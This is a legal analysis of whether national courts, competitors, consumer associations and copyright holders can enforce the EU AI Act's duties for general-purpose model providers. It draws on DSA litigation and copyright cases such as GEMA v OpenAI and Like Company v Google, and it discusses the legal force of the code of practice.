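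Opponents can also point out that the Act gives individuals no express right to enforce these duties. Article 86 does give people a right to an explanation of certain decisions made with high-risk AI systems, which suggests that the legislators created individual rights where they wanted them. Zurth, in the collection edited by Bauermeister and Schwamberger, argues that national law can help enforce an EU regulation only as far as that regulation leaves room for it. Zurth does not apply this to Article 88, but a provider could argue that if the Commission's powers are exclusive, another provision of the Act must leave room for national law.

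Supporters of private enforcement can find some in the following provisions:

- Article 2(9) leaves other EU rules on consumer protection and product safety intact.
- Article 110 adds the whole AI Act, including Chapter V, to the list of laws that consumer associations can enforce under the EU's directive on representative actions.
- Article 85 allows complaints to authorities "without prejudice to other administrative or judicial remedies". Achleitner, in the same collection, takes this as a sign that private enforcement of the Act is conceivable.

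Article 110 is the strongest of these. It would be odd for the legislators to add the whole Act to that list if they had barred national courts from enforcing one of its chapters. Article 85 is weaker support because it preserves other remedies without establishing that any exist against model providers.

The context of Article 88 also supports this view. The article opens a section about official powers, such as requests for information and evaluations. It refers to the procedural guarantees in Article 94, which protect companies from authorities, and its second paragraph explains what national authorities can ask the Commission to do. On this reading, the article divides work between public bodies and does not concern civil courts.

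### The same words in the Digital Services Act

The best evidence for this view comes from the DSA. Its Article 56, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the extra duties of the largest platforms. The same legislators used the same words two years before the AI Act. Yet Article 54 of the DSA lets users claim compensation when a platform breaches its obligations, and makes no exception for the extra duties. So "exclusive powers" in the DSA cannot mean that only the Commission may deal with a breach.

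National courts have already enforced some of the duties that fall under these exclusive powers. In October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ordered Meta to let Dutch users of Facebook and Instagram choose a feed not based on profiling, and to stop resetting that choice. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom had sued under several articles, including Article 38, one of the extra duties (Fabbri 2026, *Ineffective by design*). Meta said publicly that the Commission and other regulators should handle the matter, not national courts.

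Meta withdrew its more fundamental objections on appeal and said it would pursue them in full proceedings, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Judgment of the multi-member civil chamber of 10 March 2026* (2026). The judges therefore mainly discussed urgency and penalties. They kept the order in place and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. The case shows that a national court will enforce such a duty, but not that a court has considered and rejected the exclusivity argument.

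A German court came closer to that. In *Zugänglichkeit von De-Personalisierungsoptionen und Meldeverfahren auf sehr großen Online-Plattformen* (2026), OLG Bamberg, a higher regional court in Bavaria, held that public supervision under the DSA does not stop a consumer association from seeking an injunction. The court referred to Article 56(1), which gives "exclusive powers" to the country where a platform is established, rather than to Article 56(2), which covers the Commission. But it is hard to see why "exclusive powers" should exclude the courts in the second paragraph if it does not in the first.

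In Berlin, the research organisation Democracy Reporting International (DRI) sued X for access to public data, another of the extra duties. Berlin Regional Court II's *Ruling on Case No. 41 O 140/25 ev* (2025) rejected an early application because it was not urgent, but found that the DSA "does not oppose private law enforcement". DRI tried again before the Hungarian election, and the Berlin Court of Appeal (2026) ruled in its favour in February 2026. DRI's law firm, Hausfeld, reports in *Data access under the DSA* that this judgment is final.

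A provider can still argue that these cases differ from one under the AI Act. The Berlin Regional Court based its conclusion on the right to compensation in Article 54 of the DSA, and the AI Act has no such article. Under Article 82 of the DSA (*Requests for access restrictions and cooperation with national courts*), a national court also may not contradict a Commission decision on the same matter, and may pause its own case if the Commission has opened proceedings. The AI Act has no equivalent rules for models, which suggests that its legislators did not expect national courts and the Commission to handle the same matter.

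The lack of coordination rules is probably not decisive. In *Masterfoods* (C-344/98), a competition case from 2000, the Court of Justice derived much the same obligations as such rules would impose from member states' general duty to cooperate with the EU. A German judge would therefore have to respect a Commission decision on a model even though the AI Act does not expressly require this.

Private enforcement also faces practical objections. According to PYMNTS, a Meta spokesperson said that such cases "threaten the digital single market". Brandstätter (2026) reports that private cases can force quick changes in one country but may create a patchwork of obligations across the EU. In the Dutch case, Meta told the judges that the changes would take six to twelve months, then made them for most users in about three. But the order covers only Dutch users, so they now have choices that users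 in Belgium may not have.

Private lawsuits can also cost more than the harm they prevent. Rohner makes this point about minor data protection claims in the collection edited by Bauermeister and Schwamberger, but adds that the economic costs have to be weighed against the rights at stake. Sierek, in *Private Enforcement als Innovationshemmnis?*, asks more generally whether private enforcement holds back innovation. These concerns support limiting private claims, for example to clear breaches, more than they support reading "exclusive" as barring every claim.

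Article 88 probably prevents other authorities, but not civil courts, from enforcing the duties. The DSA's wording, the Bamberg judgment and Article 110 all support this reading. The main reason for doubt is that the AI Act does not expressly provide a right to compensation.

### Which duties a court could enforce

Even if courts have a role, not every duty in Chapter V suits a private claim. The duties in the DSA differ in a similar way. According to DSA Observatory's *Pathways to Private Enforcement of the Digital Services Act*, researchers' access to data is a strong basis for private claims, but claimants are less likely to be able to rely directly on the duty to reduce systemic risks. Access goes to an identifiable group on defined conditions, while there are many ways to reduce a risk to society.

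The table applies this reasoning and the Court's judgments to Articles 53 and 55. It gives likely outcomes, not settled law.

| Duty | Claim by a competitor, as in *Muñoz* | Claim by an injured person or company, as in *Mercedes-Benz* |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Art. 53(1)(a)) | Weak: goes only to authorities | Weak |
| Information for downstream providers (Art. 53(1)(b)) | Possible | Strong for downstream providers |
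| Copyright policy (Art. 53(1)(c)) | Strong: meant to ensure fair competition | Good for rights holders |
| Training summary (Art. 53(1)(d)) | Good, and easy to prove if missing | Good for rights holders |
| Evaluation and mitigation of systemic risks (Art. 55(1)(a) and (b)) | Weak: leaves much to the provider's judgement | Weak: protects the public as a whole |
| Incident reports (Art. 55(1)(c)) | Weak: go to authorities | Weak |
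| Cybersecurity (Art. 55(1)(d)) | Weak | Weak, but may matter in a product liability case |

The information that model providers must give downstream providers resembles the certificate in *Mercedes-Benz*. It passes from the company that made the product to the companies that rely on it, and is meant to help them understand it. If a model provider conceals a known weakness and a start-up has to withdraw its own product as a result, the start-up is the kind of victim the duty was meant to protect.

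Article 55 is closer to environmental law. In *Ministre de la Transition écologique* (C-61/21, 2022), a resident of the Paris area sought compensation from the French state for illness he attributed to air pollution. The Court held that the EU's air quality limits protect public health in general and do not give individuals a right to compensation. A provider would argue that the same is true of its duty to mitigate systemic risks.

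Most of the duties that private claimants could enforce therefore concern documents and copyright. The Commission would still be largely responsible for enforcing the duties that matter most for catastrophic risks.

### Five kinds of claim

The claims available differ between countries. Germany is a useful example because its law gives competitors and associations strong rights and scholars there have studied the issue in detail.

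| Claim | Who can bring it | What they can obtain | How far it depends on Article 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair competition (section 3a of the German Unfair Competition Act) | Competitors and certain associations | Injunction; damages for competitors | Heavily |
| Breach of a protective statute (section 823(2) of the German Civil Code) | A person or company the duty is meant to protect | Damages, injunction | Heavily |
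| Representative action (Directive 2020/1828) | Approved consumer associations | Injunction; redress where the law gives consumers a right to it | Partly, since Article 110 supports the claim |
| Contract | The provider's customer | Performance, damages, termination | Hardly |
| Product liability (Directive 2024/2853) | Injured individuals | Compensation | Hardly |

Under German unfair competition law, a company acts unfairly if it breaks a rule that is also meant to regulate market conduct in the interests of those who trade there. The breach must noticeably affect competitors, consumers or other market participants. Wolters Kluwer argues that the copyright policy and the training summary meet this test. Under Recital 106, the copyright duty should ensure a "level playing field" among providers, and under Recital 107, the summary should help people with legitimate interests to enforce their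 rights.

The claimant does not have to be the victim of a particular infringement, and an injunction does not require proof of fault. German law also allows claims for profits that a company made by breaking the rules on purpose or through gross negligence. Only associations and chambers of commerce, not competitors, can bring these claims, and the money goes to the federal budget.

**Breach of a protective statute.** Under section 823(2), a company that negligently or intentionally breaks a rule meant to protect others must compensate them. This helps downstream providers because it covers purely financial loss, which German tort law otherwise rarely compensates. The claimant must show that the rule protects people in its position, that the model provider was at fault, and that the breach caused the loss.

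Wolters Kluwer argues that both copyright-related duties protect rights holders individually, and doubts that authorities could keep track of every ignored opt-out. But a rights holder can bring this claim only for its own works, and loses the right to an injunction once the provider removes those works from the training data or publishes the required information. Compensation is limited to the actual loss, whereas in a copyright suit the claimant could demand the provider's profits or a notional licence fee.

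Directive 2020/1828 on representative actions requires member states to let approved consumer associations seek injunctions and redress for groups of consumers. An association seeking an injunction does not need to prove that any consumer lost money or that the company was at fault. An association approved in one member state for cross-border actions can sue in another.

However, the infringement must harm, or be capable of harming, the collective interests of consumers, and a missing set of instructions for software developers hardly does. An association would have a better case if it showed that a training summary had left out something that mattered to users, such as the use of their private messages. To obtain redress, it would also have to rely on an existing right, because the directive provides a procedure for enforcing such rights and does not create a new right to compensation.

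The German injunctions law lists consumer protection laws, including the DSA, but Zurth notes that the list is not exhaustive. A German association could therefore argue that the model duties count as consumer protection law even if the list does not mention them.

A downstream provider usually has a contract with its model supplier. If the contract promises documentation or compliance with applicable law, the customer can sue if the supplier breaks that promise. The court would then be enforcing the contract, not the Act, so Article 88 is hardly an obstacle. Without an express promise, the customer could argue that it was entitled to expect the model to come with the information the law requires.

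The main obstacle is usually the supplier's standard terms. They may cap damages at a few months' fees, or require disputes to go to a court or arbitrators in another country. German courts review standard terms strictly, even in contracts between businesses, but only if German law applies. A small company that clicked to accept the terms may have a valid claim but be unable to recover enough in damages to cover its legal fees.

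The Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software. Liability does not depend on fault. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, or the loss of data that they did not use for professional purposes. A competitor therefore cannot use the directive to recover lost sales.

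Suppose a company builds a health assistant on another company's model, and the assistant recommends a dangerous dose that puts a user in hospital. The user can sue the company that made the assistant. She can also sue the model provider if the model counts as a component and a defect in it made the assistant defective. The directive does not mention general-purpose models, but its definition of a component includes intangible items, so a model probably qualifies.

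The directive also makes it easier to obtain evidence. If the user presents enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court can order the provider to disclose relevant documents, such as its safety tests, while protecting trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if:

- the provider does not disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered; or
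- the damage resulted from an obvious malfunction during normal use.

If the technology's complexity still makes it excessively difficult for her to prove a defect, or its link to her injury, she may need to show only that the defect or link is likely. The provider can rebut all of these presumptions.

A breach of Article 55 may not trigger the presumption about safety rules. The article deals with large-scale risks, so a provider would argue that it is not meant to prevent one patient's overdose. That argument would be weaker if the model had helped criminals shut down a hospital's computers and a patient there had died. In either case, the court would use the AI Act only as evidence in an ordinary compensation claim, and Article 88 should not prevent that.

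In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume a causal link. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect the legislators to agree. Anyone suing under section 823(2) over a breach of the model duties therefore has to rely on the ordinary German rules of evidence. The proposal assumed that national fault-based claims would exist, so its withdrawal does not show that the EU wanted to keep such cases out of court.

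### A missing training summary in a German court

Suppose a developer in Hamburg sells a language model to German publishers. A larger French provider released a competing model in May 2026 and has never published a training summary. The Hamburg company notices this on 11 January 2027, sends a warning letter, receives no useful answer, and applies for a preliminary injunction on 5 February.

**Jurisdiction.** A company based in the EU is normally sued in its home country, here France. Under the EU's jurisdiction rules (Brussels I bis), a claimant in a tort case can also sue where the harm occurs. Unfair competition counts as a tort under these rules, so the Hamburg company can sue in Germany, where it is losing customers. German law applies because the two companies compete on the German market.

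The DRI case shows that this is less predictable than it sounds. Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026) explain in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* that one judge at the Berlin Regional Court accepted jurisdiction over X, which is based in Ireland, and another later refused it. The Court of Appeal then treated the refusal to provide data as a tort and accepted jurisdiction, but other German courts do not have to follow its ruling. If the defendant were based in the United States, German rules would also tie jurisdiction to the place of the infringement, but the order would be much harder to enforce in the United States.

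The claimant must also sue the right company, which under the AI Act is the model's provider, not another company in the same group. In the Dutch case, the court made its order against Meta's Irish company only and dismissed the claims against the American parent and the Dutch subsidiary.

**Standing.** The two companies are clearly competitors because they sell similar products to the same customers. The Hamburg company must do this business on more than a small or occasional scale, so it could not sue through a dormant company set up for that purpose. Wolters Kluwer suggests that authors could also count as competitors because they license their works on the market that supplies training material, but that is less certain.

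On breach, the provider would first rely on Article 88. If the judge rejects that defence, the provider would argue that the summary exists to help rights holders, not rival developers. But under Section 3a, the rule need only regulate the market in the interests of some participants, not the claimant in particular, and authors who license their works are participants.

The breach itself is easy to prove, because the law requires a public summary and the provider has published none. The provider might argue that its model is only a new version of an older one, so the August 2027 deadline applies. It would have to explain this in some detail, since only the provider knows how it trained the model. If it had published a vague summary, the judge would have to decide whether it was "sufficiently detailed", and the outcome would be much less certain.

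The claimant must also show that the breach has a noticeable effect on competition. It could argue that it spent money preparing its own summary and exposed itself to claims from authors, while the French provider avoided both.

**Remedy.** The court could forbid the provider from offering the model in Germany until it publishes a summary. It could fine the provider up to €250,000, payable to the state, for each breach of that order. The Dutch penalties against Meta were €100,000 a day, payable to Bits of Freedom. Damages would be harder to obtain, because the Hamburg company would have to show which customers it lost because of the missing summary.

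German courts usually expect an applicant to act within one or two months, so 25 days should be safe. DRI lost its first case against X after waiting almost ten weeks from the final refusal before it went to court.

A claimant who obtains a preliminary injunction also risks having to compensate the defendant for the resulting loss. This liability applies if a later judgment finds that the injunction was unjustified from the start, even if the claimant acted in good faith. It could bankrupt a small developer that kept a major model off the German market for a year and then lost on Article 88. Ordinary proceedings are slower but do not carry this risk, so they may be the wiser choice.

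### How a preliminary ruling would settle the dispute

If the Hamburg judge has doubts about Article 88, Article 267 of the Treaty allows the judge, like any national court, to pause the case and ask the Court of Justice how to interpret EU law. The question might be whether Article 88 prevents a national law from letting competitors ask a civil court to enforce Article 53(1)(d). The parties, the member states and the Commission can all submit their views, so the Commission could explain how far it thinks its exclusive powers extend. The answer would take about a year and a half. The judge would then apply it, and courts in other member states would have to follow the same interpretation.

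A lower court can refer a question to the Court of Justice straight away, as a regional court in Ravensburg did in *Mercedes-Benz*. The highest court in a case must refer the question unless the answer is already clear, but it need not do so in urgent proceedings if the parties can still raise the point in full proceedings. Many of the DSA cases were applications for urgent orders, which is one reason they have not yet settled the meaning of "exclusive powers". In Germany, such applications end at the higher regional courts and never reach the Federal Court of Justice.

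The answer might come from a DSA case first. Meta has appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, but Fabbri describes that appeal as procedural. The full proceedings Meta has announced are a better opportunity for an answer, because Meta could argue there that only the Commission may enforce Article 38. A ruling that the DSA's "exclusive powers" leave civil courts free to act would make it hard to read the same words differently in the AI Act, although providers would still point out that the AI Act contains no right to compensation.

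The Court could also divide enforcement between national courts and the Commission, as it does for state aid. Only the Commission can decide whether a subsidy is compatible with the EU's internal market, but national courts can order its repayment if a government paid it without notifying the Commission first. A similar division for AI models would let national courts order a provider to publish a missing summary or hand over missing documentation, and leave it to the Commission to decide whether the provider had done enough about systemic risks.

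## How copyright holders can use the Act

Copyright law already lets authors, photographers and publishers sue anyone who copies their work without permission, so they don't have to wait for the Court of Justice to interpret Article 88. Their usual problem is evidence. A novelist cannot tell from outside whether a company trained a model on her books. The AI Act gives rightsholders no right of their own to complain unless they are also downstream providers, but the copyright policy and training summary that Article 53 requires can help them gather evidence.

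### The copyright policy and the opt-out

The policy duty in Article 53(1)(c) depends on an exception in Directive 2019/790 on copyright in the digital single market. Article 4 of the directive allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns and other information), unless the rightsholder has reserved the right to mine it. For works published online, rightsholders usually reserve this right (the "opt-out") by machine-readable means. Rightsholders cannot opt out of mining by research organisations for scientific research, which Article 3 covers separately.

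A provider's policy must enable it to identify and respect these opt-outs, "including through state-of-the-art technologies". The most common opt-out is robots.txt, a file that a website's operator uses to tell crawlers which pages not to visit. Providers that have signed the code's copyright chapter commit to following it, along with other established machine-readable protocols. They also commit not to bypass paywalls and to avoid websites that courts or public authorities in Europe have recognised as persistent infringers. These commitments cover crawlers that a signatory runs itself or has others run for it. They don't cover ready-made datasets from third parties, but the duty in Article 53 does.

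Robots.txt suits publishers better than authors, because only the website's operator controls it. A photographer whose pictures appear on 50 websites cannot add an opt-out to all of them. Rightsholders would therefore like opt-outs that stay with the work, for instance in an image file's metadata. *Copyright & AI* (Wham, 2026), published on a site run by the trade association CCIA, warns the Commission against mandating opt-out methods that the industry considers ineffective and expensive, and prefers international standards. According to *EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026), OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect a common robots.txt signal against training, but the signal won't stop a chatbot from fetching a page to answer a question.

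### Training outside the EU

Copyright is territorial, so if a company copies a Spanish novel onto servers in Texas to train a model, American law normally decides whether the copying was lawful. But under Recital 106 of the AI Act, a provider that sells the model in the EU must have a copyright policy that meets EU standards, wherever the training took place.

Quintais (2025), in *Copyright, the AI Act and Extraterritoriality*, considers this one of the most prominent uncertainties in the Act's copyright rules. *All AIs on the EU* (2025) points out that the claim appears only in the recital, which has less legal force than Article 53. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright, the AI Act and extraterritoriality* adds that the recital mentions only the policy duty, not the training summary. The IPKat's *How Anne Frank will (also) have a say on copyright enforcement* argues instead that the place of training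 is irrelevant to Article 53(1)(c) and that the duty is not extraterritorial.

The IPKat's reading seems better, because the duty applies to companies that place a model on the EU market, much as safety rules apply to imported toys. The Commission could then fine a provider whose policy ignored European opt-outs when training in Texas, but the novelist would still have no claim under Spanish copyright law for the copying itself. According to TechnoLlama's *An end to the input output dichotomy in AI copyright*, Google argued similarly before the Court of Justice in March 2026, accepting that Hungarian law applied to a Hungarian publisher's claim but denying that it covered training done elsewhere.

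### The summary of training content

Under Article 53(1)(d), the summary must be "sufficiently detailed" and follow the AI Office's template, which the Commission published in July 2025. In the template, the provider states the approximate amount of each type of data, such as text or images, and when it last acquired data. The provider then describes the sources.

| Source | What the provider must publish | What a rightsholder can learn from it |
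|---|---|---|
| Public datasets | Names of the large ones (above 3% of all public data of the same type) and a description of the rest | Which datasets to search for a particular work |
| Data licensed from rightsholders | Whether the provider has such licences, and for which types of content | That some rightsholders have a deal, but not who or on what terms |
| Other private datasets | Names of those already publicly known, otherwise a general description | Usually very little |
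| Web pages | Names of the crawlers, the period of collection, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Whether a website with a lot of content was included |

Small and medium-sized providers need to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. If a crawler visited a million domains, a large company would have to name 100,000 of them and a start-up only 1,000.

The provider must also describe how it respects opt-outs. If it keeps training the model on new data, it must update the summary every six months, or sooner after a significant change. For models released before August 2025, it can leave gaps where it no longer has the information or could recover it only with disproportionate effort, but it must identify and justify them.

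Rightsholders mainly criticise the template for identifying sources rather than works. In July 2025 a broad coalition of organisations representing European authors, performers and publishers said that the template, the code and the Commission's guidelines failed to deliver the protection promised in the Act. A list of domains is least useful to individuals. A regional newspaper may well be in the top 10%, because most websites are tiny, but a poet's homepage probably isn't, and the provider may have found the poems on another site.

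Providers reply that their choice of data is a large part of what distinguishes one model from another, so a detailed list would help their competitors. When Google signed the code in July 2025, it warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow the development of AI in Europe. Both sides can cite Recital 107, under which the summary must help copyright holders enforce their rights, but should be comprehensive "instead of technically detailed" and take due account of trade secrets.

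The providers' argument is convincing for how they filter and combine their data, but weaker for domain names, since website operators can often see a company's crawler in their own logs. Providers could also disclose some details confidentially to the rightsholders concerned. A pending case about a Belgian law on payments to press publishers involves a similar solution. According to CJEU's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026), Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the Court of Justice, considers that a member state may require online services to give publishers the information needed to calculate a payment, provided that it is limited to what is necessary and publishers keep it confidential. Under a similar rule for training data, a publisher could learn which of its own pages a provider had used without anything being revealed to competitors.

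### The complaint contact in the code

Measure 1.5 of the code's copyright chapter lets rightsholders complain directly to providers that have signed the code. Each signatory must name an electronic point of contact and set up a way to submit complaints. Complaints can come from affected rightsholders or their representatives, including collecting societies, which manage rights on behalf of authors.

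A complaint must be "sufficiently substantiated and adequately precise" and must concern a breach of the chapter's commitments. A newspaper's complaint would be stronger if it included the addresses of the affected pages, an archived copy of the site's robots.txt file, and server logs showing that the provider's crawler visited after the opt-out was in place. The signatory must deal with the complaint diligently, without arbitrariness and within a reasonable time. It can disregard complaints that are manifestly unfounded or that repeat an earlier complaint from the same rightsholder.

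The chapter does not specify what the provider must do if the complaint is justified. The provider can exclude the newspaper from future crawls, delete the articles from its datasets and filter its chatbot's answers. Removing the articles' influence from a model it has already trained is much harder, and the code does not require it.

If a signatory refuses to act, the code provides no appeal, deadline or penalty. The rightsholder can send the correspondence to the AI Office, which has already asked providers about copyright, but the office does not have to open a case or reply. A refusal isn't necessarily a breach of Article 53, because the Act does not mention a complaint contact. But repeated refusals in clear cases would suggest that the provider has not put its copyright policy into practice, and the Commission could pursue that under Article 53(1)(c).

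Even an unsuccessful complaint can help in court, because it proves that the provider knew about the opt-out from a certain date. The code expressly leaves rightsholders' other legal remedies intact. Rightsholders can't rely on Measure 1.5 against Meta or xAI, because neither has signed the copyright chapter.

### Using the Act in a copyright suit

To win a case about training, a rightsholder must prove that she owns the work, that the provider copied it, and that the copyright law she relies on applies where the copying took place. The provider will usually reply that Article 4 of the copyright directive allowed the copying. The AI Act can help her with some of these points, but she must still prove her case under copyright law.

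Suppose a Danish newspaper blocked a provider's crawler in January 2026, and the provider's summary lists the newspaper's domain and shows that the crawler collected data from September to December 2026. The summary is good evidence that the provider took something from the newspaper after the opt-out, though it doesn't prove that the provider copied a particular article. EU law on enforcing intellectual property (Directive 2004/48) allows a court to order a company to produce specific documents once the claimant has presented reasonably available evidence for its claim. The newspaper could use the summary to support a request for the crawler's records, and the court could protect any trade secrets in them.

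The summary may also list a dataset known to contain pirated books. An author could then argue that the provider never had lawful access, in which case the exception does not apply even if she hadn't opted out. If the summary lists neither her publisher's website nor such a dataset, the provider may still have obtained the book from a smaller source that the template does not require it to name.

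A breach of the policy duty adds little to a copyright claim. Where EU copyright law applies, a provider that ignored a valid opt-out infringed copyright whether or not it had a policy. The missing policy mainly helps to show negligence, which matters for damages in countries such as Germany. A good policy is also no defence to unlawful copying. If the copying took place outside the EU, for example in Texas, the copyright holder may have no EU copyright claim, only the less certain claims under national law for breach of the Act itself.

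Courts, not the Commission, decide individual claims of copyright infringement. Under Recital 108, the AI Office checks whether a provider has a copyright policy and has published a summary of its training content, but does not examine the training data work by work.

### GEMA v OpenAI: proof from the model's own answers

In November 2025 the Munich I Regional Court decided a case in which the claimant did not need a training summary. GEMA, which manages rights for composers, lyricists and music publishers in Germany, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. ChatGPT reproduced large parts of them in response to simple prompts. The lyrics were too long and complex for this to be a coincidence, so the court concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised them.

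According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the court held that both the memorisation and the answers infringed copyright and that the exception for text and data mining did not cover either. The court reasoned that the exception allows copying a work to analyse it, but not storing it in a model in reproducible form. According to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*, the court issued an injunction, ordered OpenAI to disclose information and left the amount of damages to be decided later.

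The judgment rests on German copyright law, not on a breach of the AI Act. It is not yet final, because OpenAI appealed in early December 2025 (MME, 2026) and the case was still pending before the Munich Higher Regional Court in May 2026 (Hogan Lovells, *GEMA v. OpenAI*).

GEMA's method works best for famous texts, which appear on many websites and are therefore more likely to be memorised by models. A model may have been trained on a little-known novel without being able to reproduce any of it, so its author most needs a useful summary of the training data.

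### Like Company v Google: no proof of training

The first case on generative AI to reach the Court of Justice shows what happens without such proof. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian websites, including a news site, sued Google in Budapest, claiming that Google had used Like Company's articles to train the models behind its chatbot Gemini and had reused the articles in Gemini's answers. Like Company relied on a special EU right that protects press publishers against online use of their publications, not on copyright in the articles.

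Its main example was a report that a Hungarian singer wanted to bring dolphins to the lake. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways* that when somebody asked Gemini to summarise the article, the chatbot described a pool 25 metres long and 5 metres deep. These details were not in the article.

The Hungarian court referred four questions to the CJEU in April 2025, and Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. He advised the judges not to answer the two questions about training. According to the CJEU's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had used Like Company's articles to train its models, and he did not regard training as an "online use" of them. He added for completeness that the exception for text and data mining generally allows training on protected works.

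He considered the chatbot's answers more relevant. Gemini can retrieve articles from the web when a user asks a question, and in his view this can infringe the publisher's right in either of two situations:

- the chatbot obtained the article unlawfully, for example by bypassing a paywall;
- the answer recognisably copies the article's wording to such an extent that the user no longer needs to read the original.

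Anyone may still use facts, and he thought the dolphin answer probably did not infringe. But he rejected Google's argument that publishers who make their articles freely accessible implicitly agree to this use.

Cornelißen reports that Szpunar pointed to the AI Act's training summary when he discussed how rightsholders could check whether a provider had respected their opt-outs. Rightsholders can only partly check this from the summary, because it describes the provider's general measures and lists its largest sources but doesn't show how the provider treated a particular page. The summary also covers only training, so Like Company could not use it to find out which articles Gemini retrieves to answer questions.

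The judges began deliberating after the opinion and do not have to follow it. If they accept the Advocate General's advice, they will explain when a chatbot's answers infringe the press publishers' right but leave open whether training is lawful. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) describes some of his views on the hypothetical questions as provisional, so rightsholders may still persuade the Court otherwise in a later case.

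### The LAION case: an opt-out that came too early

That later case could come from Hamburg. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued the non-profit LAION, which had compiled a public dataset of 5.85 billion pairs of images and descriptions for training AI. To check one of the descriptions, LAION had downloaded one of his pictures from a picture agency's website, although the site's terms prohibited automated downloads.

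In September 2024 the Hamburg Regional Court dismissed the case, using the AI Act to interpret the copyright directive. It reasoned that because Article 53(1)(c) of the Act requires model providers to respect opt-outs under Article 4 of the directive, the legislators must have assumed that the Article 4 exception covers creating training datasets. Providers can cite the same reasoning, so a duty intended to help rightsholders has also strengthened the main defence against them. But the court also suggested that an opt-out in ordinary language might be machine-readable, partly because the Act calls for providers to use state-of-the-art technology.

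The Hamburg Higher Regional Court dismissed Kneschke's appeal in December 2025. It held that he had not shown that software could reliably read the agency's terms in the second half of 2021, when LAION downloaded the picture, according to *Robert Kneschke v LAION* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The rightsholder therefore must prove a valid machine-readable opt-out. The user of the work must then prove that it complied, according to *AI Training* (heise online). *LAION Round 2* (Open Future, 2025) calls the judgment the first substantive court analysis of what makes an opt-out machine-readable in the context of AI.

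The same terms might be valid today. Szpunar accepts a reservation in a website's terms of use if current crawlers can reliably understand it, and language models now read such terms easily. Until a higher court confirms this, rightsholders would be safer using robots.txt as well.

Kneschke has appealed to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, where the case was pending in May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V*. He could lose even if the court agrees with him on the opt-out, because the appeal court also held that LAION could copy the picture for scientific research, and copyright holders cannot opt out of copying for that purpose. A commercial provider that copies the pictures in LAION's dataset to train its own model would normally need to rely on Article 4 and respect opt-outs.

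### Should courts presume that a provider used a work?

In March 2026 the European Parliament adopted a resolution calling for part of the burden of proof to shift to providers. It asked the Commission to propose requiring an itemised list of the protected works used in training. If a provider did not meet its transparency duties, a court would presume that it had used the claimant's work, and the provider could rebut this with evidence. The resolution isn't binding, and only the Commission can propose such a law.

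French senators proposed a different trigger in December 2025. Under their bill, a court would presume that a provider had used a work as soon as some indication made this plausible, such as an answer from its model that resembles the work. This would help authors even against providers that have published a complete summary, but the presumption would also be easier to invoke in weak cases.

The best argument for a presumption is that the provider, not the rightsholder, has the records. Like Company could not show that its articles were in Gemini's training data, while Google was in a much better position to check. Opponents fear that providers would face claims from anyone who has published online. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, treats such a presumption as a major barrier to data access and prefers the present system of opt-outs. It also argues that training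 may not be the best stage at which to protect creators, since copyright still applies to what a model produces.

The Parliament's version seems easier to defend because a provider could avoid the presumption by meeting its transparency duties. However, an itemised list might be impossible to compile for a model trained on billions of web pages, whose authors the provider often can't identify. A searchable index of web addresses would be more practical and would let most rightsholders check whether the provider had used their work. Either way, the presumption would cover only the use of a work, not copyright infringement. An author who had not validly opted out could still lose, because Article 4 would normally have allowed the provider to copy a work to which it had lawful access.

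## Whether a promise in the code of practice binds the company that made it

A company that signed the code of practice can break it and still comply with the AI Act. The code's three chapters contain twelve commitments, according to Digital Policy Alert, and many are more specific than the duties in the Act. For example, if a signatory ignores a newspaper's complaint, the newspaper can show that the company broke a promise, but perhaps not that it broke the law.

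Some lawyers treat the code as a voluntary aid, so a company commits no offence by departing from it. Others think signing has enough legal consequences to make the code nearly binding. The law firm Paul, Weiss has written something in support of each view. In a note on the code, it said that the code creates no legally binding obligations. In a later note on the Commission's guidelines, the firm headed one point "The Code is King", because companies that refuse to sign may face closer scrutiny.

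### What signing changes under the Act

The European Commission's own statements support the reading that the code is voluntary. In its questions and answers on the code, the Commission states that "The Code does not impose obligations" and describes the code as guidance on duties that providers already have. Breaking a code is not among the grounds for a fine in Article 101. The Commission also says that a signatory may withdraw at any time and that, if the code changes, it will invite, but not require, signatories to sign the new version.

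The signature form is less clear. The European Commission wants it signed by someone with enough authority "to bind the provider", such as a senior executive. A claimant would have only a weak argument that the signature creates a contract with the Commission, because the Commission denies that the code creates obligations and lets companies leave whenever they like. But the words "to bind the provider" may matter in consumer law.

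The other reading is based on Articles 53(4) and 55(2). Until a harmonised standard exists, providers may rely on a code to demonstrate that they meet their duties. Providers that do not "adhere" to an approved code or comply with a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance".

Much depends on whether to "adhere" to the code means to sign it or to follow it. If it means signing, a company that signs the code and then ignores it owes no further explanation under these articles. If it means following the code, a signatory that breaks a commitment must show another adequate way of complying on that point, just as Meta must, having never signed. Article 56(7) supports the first meaning, since it uses the word for joining a code. But under Article 89(1), the AI Office is to monitor adherence, and it would have little to monitor if adherence ended with a signature. The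 second meaning is better, since otherwise a company could satisfy the Act by signing and doing nothing.

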